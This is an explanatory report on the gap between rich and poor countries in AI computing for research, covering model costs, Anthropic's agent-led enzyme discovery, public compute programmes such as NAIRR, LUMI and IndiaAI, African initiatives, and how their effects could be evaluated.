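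Small models are enough for much research. The 7-billion-parameter model that Castro-Torres and colleagues used processed roughly 25,000 abstracts per GPU hour. At that rate, a sociologist could sort 10,000 abstracts in less than half an hour on a similar GPU. The Chinese company Alibaba supplied the model, a Spanish public institute supplied the GPUs, and the institute's researchers published the results. A university elsewhere could do the same on a smaller scale if it had someone to install the model and check its answers.

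A university that uses a cheaper model gives up some performance on harder tasks. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which nobody can download, passed 85%. Ergo cost a tenth as much to run. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so a university that wants a free model has other options.

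Whether Opus or Ergo is the better buy depends on local wages. Suppose that Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo costs 10 cents. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves $90 but fails 20 more times, so it is the better choice if someone can repair each extra failure for less than $4.50. That amount pays for nine minutes of a programmer's time at $30 an hour, or an hour and a half at $3 an hour. A laboratory in a low-wage country could therefore do well with Ergo, provided that it has a programmer who notices the failures. A lone epidemiologist who can't read the code would be better off with Opus.

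### The DNA search and the converted classroom

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model, working as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes.

The agents worked for a total of 19,950 hours, about as many as one person works in 11 years. The cost depends on how much text each agent read and wrote. Assuming rates of $1 and $10 per agent hour to show the scale, the search would have cost about $20,000 or $200,000. A well-funded group anywhere could afford the lower sum, while the higher one is close to the size of the Lacuna grant. Anthropic owns the model, so it pays less for such a search than an outside customer would.

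Anthropic supplied the model, computing and staff, and also announced the discovery. Laboratory results were missing, as with AlphaFold. According to CNN's October 2026 article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does.

Credit for the finding is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them (*The New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

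If Mestre is right, a university team had reached the result without 950 agents, and the extra computing made the work faster. Speed matters because the first to announce a discovery usually gets the credit. A group with little computing power could choose a good question, do most of the work and lose the credit to a company that finishes the search in a day.

Nicolás Wolovick's laboratory at the University of Córdoba in Argentina, a converted classroom with outdated chips, is near the other end of the scale. The Decoder contrasts it with a $60 billion data-centre project in Texas. Even if a laboratory like that could keep five agents running day and night, it would need more than five months to match what Anthropic's agents did in 21 hours. Its old chips would also limit it to a smaller model, which might miss what Anthropic's agents found. Renting access to a company's model would solve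 both problems for anyone who could pay in dollars.

This contrast doesn't show how much computing power adds to research, because the two cases differ in many other ways. Wolovick is a computer scientist, while the agents were doing biology, and Anthropic also had specialists, money and early access to its own models. A fair test would give the same search to two similar teams with different amounts of computing time. The study of American supercomputer users comes much closer to that, because their allocations depended partly on how busy the machines were.

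Argentina's biologists write about AlphaFold in almost as large a share of their papers as American biologists do, so one poorly equipped room does not represent the whole country. A country can be close to the leaders in research where someone else has paid for the computing, and far behind where its researchers have to supply their own.

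## What has been done and proposed to narrow the gap

Governments, companies and aid agencies have tried to supply each of the inputs that researchers in poorer countries lack. Many of these efforts are still proposals, others have a budget but no users yet, and a few have already given researchers computing time, data or training.

### Public computers for AI research

The largest programmes supply computing power, and most of them serve researchers in the countries that pay for them.

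In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2023 and estimated it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using machines that government agencies already had and resources that companies contributed. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

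To run it, the foundation has awarded $35 million over five years to an operations centre in San Diego (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for an application website, user support, training and coordination between the organisations that supply the computers. Other budgets pay for most of the computers, so the $35 million does not measure how much computing researchers get.

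The NAIRR pilot gave resources to about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch. NSF puts the total at over 800 research projects. NSF's earlier *NAIRR at 2 years* reported more than 600 teams and 6,000 students.

Researchers can apply to the NAIRR Pilot at any time with a proposal of under three pages, and other scientists review proposals about once a month, according to slides from the Information Sciences Institute. Successful projects run for 12 months, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Under the rules described in Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), each project must involve AI, and every user must work through an organisation physically based in the United States. A researcher at a Kenyan university therefore can't use the machines, even as a partner in an American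 team's project.

In 2024, reviewers for the National AI Research Resource pilot approved 50 projects, but the pilot initially had resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

Some of the NAIRR pilot's computing time has gone to scientists who were already well equipped. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer went to the work of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Another award went to a University of Louisiana at Lafayette team that studies how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. *Two Years In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that takes part in the pilot, reports that under-resourced institutions make up only a fraction of the users. NSF has announced a $100 million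 programme of state and regional centres intended to reach more of these institutions.

The European Union's countries share their largest supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, buys them jointly with groups of countries. Half of the time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, goes to applicants from across Europe, and the rest goes to the countries that helped pay for it, in proportion to what they paid.

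Applicants for the European half compete in calls of different sizes. The largest allocations are open to every field of science, to industry and to the public sector, but applicants must justify their need for so much computing and their capacity to use it (Juuvinmaa, 2026, *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*). A team that has never used a supercomputer would find that hard and would have to start with a small test allocation. Each country sets the rules for its own share. In 2026, only researchers at Finnish institutions and companies could apply for Finland's largest allocations, and their results should be open (LUMI, *Call for proposals open for Finnish researchers*).

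Sharing supercomputers helps small countries most. In August 2026 EuroHPC signed a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, which should open to users in 2027 with ten times the AI capacity of its predecessor, LUMI. The consortium has six members: Estonia, Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Norway and Poland (UT HPC, *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI*, 2026). The contract comes to about €280 for every person in Estonia, which would struggle to buy such a machine alone. Academics will have to share it with companies, since its centre also supports industry (Kutilainen, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, 2026).

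EuroHPC's members also include countries much poorer than Finland, such as Serbia, North Macedonia, Montenegro and Türkiye, but none in Africa or South Asia.

RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a European Commission initiative for scientists who use AI, is meant to bring computing, data, money and staff together. A pilot started in November 2025 with €107 million. About €58 million of that is for research networks and doctoral training, partly to attract scientists to Europe, which could draw staff away from universities in poorer countries. In October 2025, the Commission announced a larger commitment of €600 million for scientists' computing.

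India subsidises access to privately owned GPUs. In March 2024 its government approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, with the largest part for computing. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, but companies had made about 38,000 available by late 2025, and in February 2026 the government said it would add 20,000 more. Universities, students, start-ups and public agencies apply through an online portal, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill. Users pay about ₹65 an hour on average, or roughly 75 US cents.

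At that price, 1,000 GPU hours cost $750, compared with $2,000 at the usual rental price. Average income in India is roughly $2,700 a year, so the cost falls from about three-quarters of a year's income to just over a quarter.

However, the number of GPUs on offer is a poor guide to how much academics use, because companies that build language models have received very large allocations. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, got 4,096 GPUs for six months. That is up to about 18 million GPU hours, enough to give 18,000 researchers 1,000 hours each.

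### Effects on the gap between countries

NAIRR and EuroHPC may help a modest university in Louisiana or Estonia catch up with richer ones nearby. But they also add computing power in countries that already had the most, and researchers elsewhere mostly can't apply. If more computing time leads to more papers, as it did for users of American supercomputers, the programmes will tend to widen the gap between countries.

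These programmes have probably had little effect on national publication totals so far. If each of the 900 American teams published two extra papers a year, they would add 1,800 papers, well under 1% of US output. The effect could be larger in fields that need a lot of computing, and it could grow further if the programmes reach the size that the American task force proposed.

Researchers abroad can also benefit from the results. One American team is using NAIRR's computers to train a model on more than 134 million pictures and descriptions to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases. If the team lets anyone download the model, the bean researchers in Arusha could adapt it to Tanzanian farms without using American computers. Requiring publicly funded models to be open would cost the paying countries little and help researchers elsewhere. Finland comes close in the call for its largest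 projects, but it asks for journal articles, theses or datasets, which are less useful than a trained model to a team with few GPUs.

### Sharing computers across borders

In October 2026, Finland offered to help South African researchers use the LUMI supercomputer. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) was warning of a shortage of AI computing at the time (Van Rooyen, 2026, *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*). The two countries had not reached an agreement by 1 November (Whitehead, 2026, *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer*).

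Finland funds joint projects on the LUMI supercomputer with some other countries, and an agreement with South Africa could work the same way. A project can receive up to €500,000 over three years, according to the Research Council of Finland's *2026 International collaboration in high-performance computing*. The partners must be in Colorado, Minnesota, Texas, Japan or Canada, or at the US space agency NASA. Partners in EuroHPC's European countries qualify through a separate route, but partners in Africa do not qualify through either.

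The places on the list have an agreement or understanding with a Finnish ministry or agency. Canada and Finland agreed to cooperate in January 2025, and Finland then chose a project with Canadian, American and Japanese partners for funding from 2026, according to the Research Council of Finland. South African researchers might therefore get access to LUMI within a year or two of an agreement.

They would get computing time this way, but little money, because the grants go to a Finnish institution and mostly pay salaries there. The project leader must have a close connection with Finland, so a South African group would need a Finnish partner interested in the same question. The scheme is also small. Twelve projects shared €6.4 million for 2026 to 2028, and ten will share the same amount for 2027 to 2029, according to the Research Council of Finland's *Suomen Akatemialta rahoitusta kansainvälisen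 tutkimusyhteistyön vahvistamiseen suurteholaskennassa* (2026).

Even 1% of LUMI's time would be a lot of computing for a university. The machine has about 12,000 GPUs, so that share is roughly a million GPU hours a year, which would cost about $2 million to rent. But LUMI's GPUs are made by AMD, and a lot of research software needs changes to run well on anything but Nvidia's chips. South African teams would need engineers who can make those changes.

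In October 2026, Nigeria proposed that African countries pool their computing resources so that researchers could run AI work too large for any one country (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). African leaders had already put AI at the centre of a summit in Nairobi in May. A few years ago, African AI policy was mostly about ethics, digital literacy and start-ups, but governments now discuss regional computing capacity (Ndege, 2026, *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*).

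The benefit of pooling GPUs depends on how the pool works. The simplest version is a shared queue, which sends work to idle machines. If ten countries each had a cluster of 64 GPUs that was busy 30% of the time, a shared queue could let them use up to 3.9 million more GPU hours a year without buying more chips.

With a shared queue, each job would still have to fit on one country's 64 GPUs, because training a single model on machines in several countries needs extremely fast connections between them. For larger jobs, the countries would have to buy one large machine together, as the LUMI countries did, and agree on where to put it, who runs it and whose data may cross which border. A shared queue would help if African clusters often stand idle, and a joint purchase would help if they are already full. Good figures on how busy the existing clusters are would therefore help the countries choose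 before anybody commits money.

In South Africa, the CSIR leads a scheme that reuses hardware from retired supercomputers at the University of the Witwatersrand and other institutions, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa reusing decommissioned supercomputer hardware to compete on the global stage*. Old machines are a cheap way to train students and system administrators, but they use more electricity per calculation than new ones and break down more often, so they suit AI-based research less well.

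### Data commons and open science

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* proposed a shared global computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. It also called for more open data and open-source AI, which would let researchers in poorer countries build on work others have funded. Open-weight models, mostly released by companies, already provide part of this. Data about poorer countries are much harder to get because someone has to collect them there.

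In a regional data commons, institutions from several countries pool their data under common rules, so that each can use what the others have collected. This helps most when each country has too few cases on its own. Suppose ten countries each have genetic and health records for 5,000 people. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a joint study of 50,000 would have less than a third of the error of one country's study (√10 ≈ 3.2). Pooling works best if the populations are genetically similar and the clinics record diseases in the same way.

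H3Africa was a programme of genetic research led by African institutions. The US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust gave it about $176 million from 2012 to 2022. In 2020 its researchers reported more than three million previously unknown genetic variants in the genomes of 426 people from 50 ethnic and language groups. The programme also trained people to analyse the data. Ten years of funding, which is unusual for a donor project, made its results possible, but the research still depended on foreign funders.

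Speech data are relatively cheap to collect. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, or about $240 per hour of speech. Google is also funding work to modernise Africa's public data for use with AI, according to its *A New Blueprint to empower Africa's next generation of AI builders*.

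Open data can help well-equipped foreign laboratories more than the people who collected it. A group in California with a hundred GPUs may publish the best paper on a Kenyan dataset before the Kenyan team has finished its first analysis. H3Africa dealt with this by giving its own teams a head start. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria drafted a licence, Nwulite Obodo, that gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones. Such rules may keep some researchers away, since few people want to negotiate over a dataset when they can download another for free.

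### Teaching AI at African universities

The biggest recent training programme for African universities uses Google's money and course materials. *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa* (Eusebe and Yeh, March 2026) announced $4 million from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, for the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian non-profit. FATE and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) train lecturers and teaching assistants, who then teach students in the last two years of a science or engineering degree.

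The lecturers first complete four free online courses, which take about 18 hours, and then attend a week of workshops at no cost. Their universities receive grants for teaching the full set of eight courses, according to AIMS South Africa's *The programme*. Students build a small language model, learn to adapt an existing one using little data, and finish with a project of at least 20 hours. They also learn to check whether a model has memorised its training examples and to train one on a single GPU. The bean-disease project in Arusha needed much the same skills.

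FATE Foundation and Google plan to reach 30,900 students within three years through 292 lecturers and assistants at 30 or more universities, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *FATE Foundation, Google to launch advanced AI upskilling programme in Africa*. The programme would cost about $130 per student, with about 106 students per instructor.

Most of the teaching is still to come. AIMS planned a pilot workshop near Cape Town for June 2026. The Nigerian part, with ten universities and $1.1 million, started in August, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The South African part followed in November with lecturers from five universities, according to Whitehead's *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities* (2026). The plan includes ten South African universities, so five had yet to join.

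Eusebe and Yeh justify the programme partly by noting that Africa has a fifth of the world's people but makes only 1.8% of contributions to AI research. The programme covers Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Ghana. None is a low-income country, and all four already contribute to Africa's AI research. Success there could raise Africa's share while leaving countries such as Malawi or Burundi further behind them.

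The courses also don't create jobs for people who complete them. TechCabal's *How Google plans to spend ₦3bn to modernise how Nigeria teaches AI* describes a broader plan in which Google divides about $2 million among five non-governmental organisations, and cites GSMA's finding that universities usually lack the money to recruit experts. A lecturer who learns to train language models will be more attractive to banks and foreign companies, but the university will still pay the old salary.

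Donors can pay for research posts as well as courses. In November 2023 Britain, Canada and other partners announced £80 million for AI in Africa, including plans for at least eight AI laboratories at African universities. A laboratory funded for several years gives trained people a reason to stay, but costs far more per person than a course.

### Research money and the United Nations

Some grants pay for a whole project, including its data, staff and computing. In October 2026 the University of Cape Town won $1.6 million from Google.org to map genetic variants that affect how African patients' bodies process medicines, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). It was one of 17 winners chosen from more than 3,000 applicants to share $36 million. A competition like this can pay for a few excellent projects but can't support a country's research system.

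The United Nations has proposed a more lasting source of money. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways of paying for AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries through voluntary contributions. António Guterres responded by proposing a Global Fund on AI, and in February 2026 he said its target was $3 billion, which is less than 50 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries. Because this was a fundraising target, it does not count as money that researchers can apply for.

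African governments have set a much higher target. In April 2025 a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from public, private and charitable sources. Sub-Saharan Africa spends about 0.5% of its roughly $2 trillion annual output on all research, or $10 billion, so the proposed fund equals about six years of the region's research spending. Much of the money would have to come from investors who expect a return, and they would have more reason to pay for data centres with commercial customers than for computing time for epidemiologists.

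A smaller agreement is closer to researchers' needs. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the mobile operators' association GSMA have signed a partnership on African AI that puts access to computing first (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). They signed it around the beginning of October 2026, so it has had little time to provide any computing. UNDP also runs innovation centres at African universities, where researchers could use such computing and get help with it.

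### Idle machines

Donors like to fund equipment because it is visible and they pay for it only once. The recipient then needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and someone who knows how to run it. Many of the African institutions that Korir and colleagues surveyed had nobody with experience running such equipment.

Free computing time in a rich country raises a similar problem. After its first year in NAIRR, OpenMined concluded that "simply listing resources on a portal is not enough" and that researchers need training and continuing support. The new American operations centre will have staff to provide this. In India, the companies that own the GPUs must also keep them running, so a university doesn't need a machine room or a technician, but it still needs someone who can write the code.

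This objection is a reason to fund people as well as machines. It is a weaker reason to oppose computing grants in general, because a grant for renting GPUs costs nothing while nobody uses it.

### Owning or renting

Several African officials and scholars want their countries to own their computing infrastructure. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, who heads Nigeria's information technology agency, has urged African countries to build their own datasets and computing infrastructure and warned against dependence on foreign technology, according to ThisDay's *Africa Must Harness Data, ComputingPower to Develop AI, Says NITDA DG* (2025). An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that countries need to own their digital infrastructure and that this requires large investments and special industrial policies.

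Renting is often cheaper than owning, and the difference depends on how heavily an owned machine is used. The table gives the cost of one GPU hour on servers with eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, at $40,000 a chip. The costs are based on a four-year server life, a power draw of 10 kilowatts per server at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and one engineer earning $30,000 a year. They exclude the building, cooling, taxes and server parts other than the chips.

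| | Busy 80% of the time | Busy 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One server and one engineer | $2.20 | $8.80 |
| Ten servers sharing one engineer | $1.70 | $6.90 |

At a rental price of $2, a single server would have to be busy 88% of the time to pay for itself, and very few university departments could manage that. Ten servers would need to be busy 69% of the time, which a national or regional centre with many users might achieve. By this calculation, renting is the better choice for a university, while owning is better for a group of countries if there is enough demand. India's subsidised price of 75 cents is lower than any figure in the table.

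A country may want its own machines for reasons other than cost. It can use them to process hospital records that may not leave its territory, and its researchers can pay in local currency. A foreign government or company also can't switch the machines off. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, researchers who depended on them had no say.

Local ownership removes only some of this dependence. The country would still have to buy chips from Nvidia or AMD, under American export rules, and replace them every few years. Open licences can do more for less money. Google DeepMind's courses come with licences that let anyone copy and change them, so an African university could keep teaching them after Google's funding ends in 2028, though it would have to find the money for lecturers itself.

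### Computing or more basic needs

The $4 million that Google.org gave for teaching would buy two million GPU hours, or pay 33 engineers $30,000 a year for four years. Choosing between such uses is hard because there is evidence on both sides.

Researchers in low-income countries often lack electricity, journal subscriptions, laboratory supplies and time for research between lectures. Malawi's weather service, for example, needed measuring stations, and its forecasts would have been poor if a ministry had spent the money for them on GPUs.

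Extra computing time can still do a lot for a team that already has a question, staff and tested programs, as it did for the American supercomputer users. Poorer countries have such teams too, including the data scientists in Africa's competitions who work on laptops. One of their projects might lack only a few hundred dollars of computing.

A thousand hours for each of 500 such projects would cost $1 million, whereas raising the pay of a country's lecturers would cost many times that every year. A government can therefore offer small amounts of computing to teams that are ready for it without giving up much else. A national data centre, however, would use money that could otherwise go to salaries and laboratories.

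### Whether any programme has raised research output

Boudou and McKeon's study of XSEDE, the American supercomputer network that preceded NAIRR, is the best evidence that public computing programmes raise output. No study of this quality exists for such programmes in low- or middle-income countries.

Most programmes count the people they have served. NSF's two-year review lists teams, students and example projects, and refers to a progress update with measurable outcomes. Such outcomes show what the teams did with the resources, but to show what the resources added, NSF would also need to know what similar teams did without them.

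LUMI's supporters point to the publications it has contributed to. According to Forum Nordic, researchers had used the machine in about 3,500 projects in 30 disciplines and acknowledged it in over 280 peer-reviewed articles, including 34 in the *Nature* family of journals. That is about one article for every 12 or 13 projects. The ratio is low partly because many projects are small tests, articles can take years to appear, and authors sometimes forget to acknowledge the computing centre. In Strasbourg and Turin, a search of acknowledgments missed about a third of the papers produced with such machines. The figures also don't show how many of the articles would have appeared without LUMI.

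The teaching programme in Africa has targets for students and lecturers, but none for research. Its funding will end before its first students can finish a doctorate and publish, which will take several years. An evaluation that stops in 2028 could show that thousands of people completed the courses, but not whether any of them became researchers. The RAISE pilot in Europe and the partnership between UNDP and GSMA are too recent to evaluate.

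The closest evidence from poorer countries is about access to journals. Publishers and UN agencies give universities in developing countries free or cheap online access to research articles through a scheme that includes a part for environmental science. Mueller-Langer, Scheufen and Waelbroeck's *Does online access promote research in developing countries?* (2020) compared institutions in five developing countries before and after they joined, and found that joining increased the number of articles they published. The most productive institutions gained the most, and the least productive barely benefited.

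Free computing may well follow the same pattern, since a GPU is at least as hard to use as a journal article. If so, a programme open to every university in Africa would narrow the gap between Cape Town and Boston but widen the one between Cape Town and Lilongwe, unless it also paid for staff at the weaker universities.

Organisers could measure the effect of their support at low cost. When reviewers approve more projects than a programme has room for, as they did in the first NAIRR round, organisers could draw lots among equally good applicants and follow both groups for five years. The 35 projects that got resources in 2024 and the 15 that did not would be too few for a clear answer, but several hundred would be enough. Nigeria's pool and any Finnish scheme for South Africa would probably attract more good applications than they could accept, so both could use a lottery from the start.
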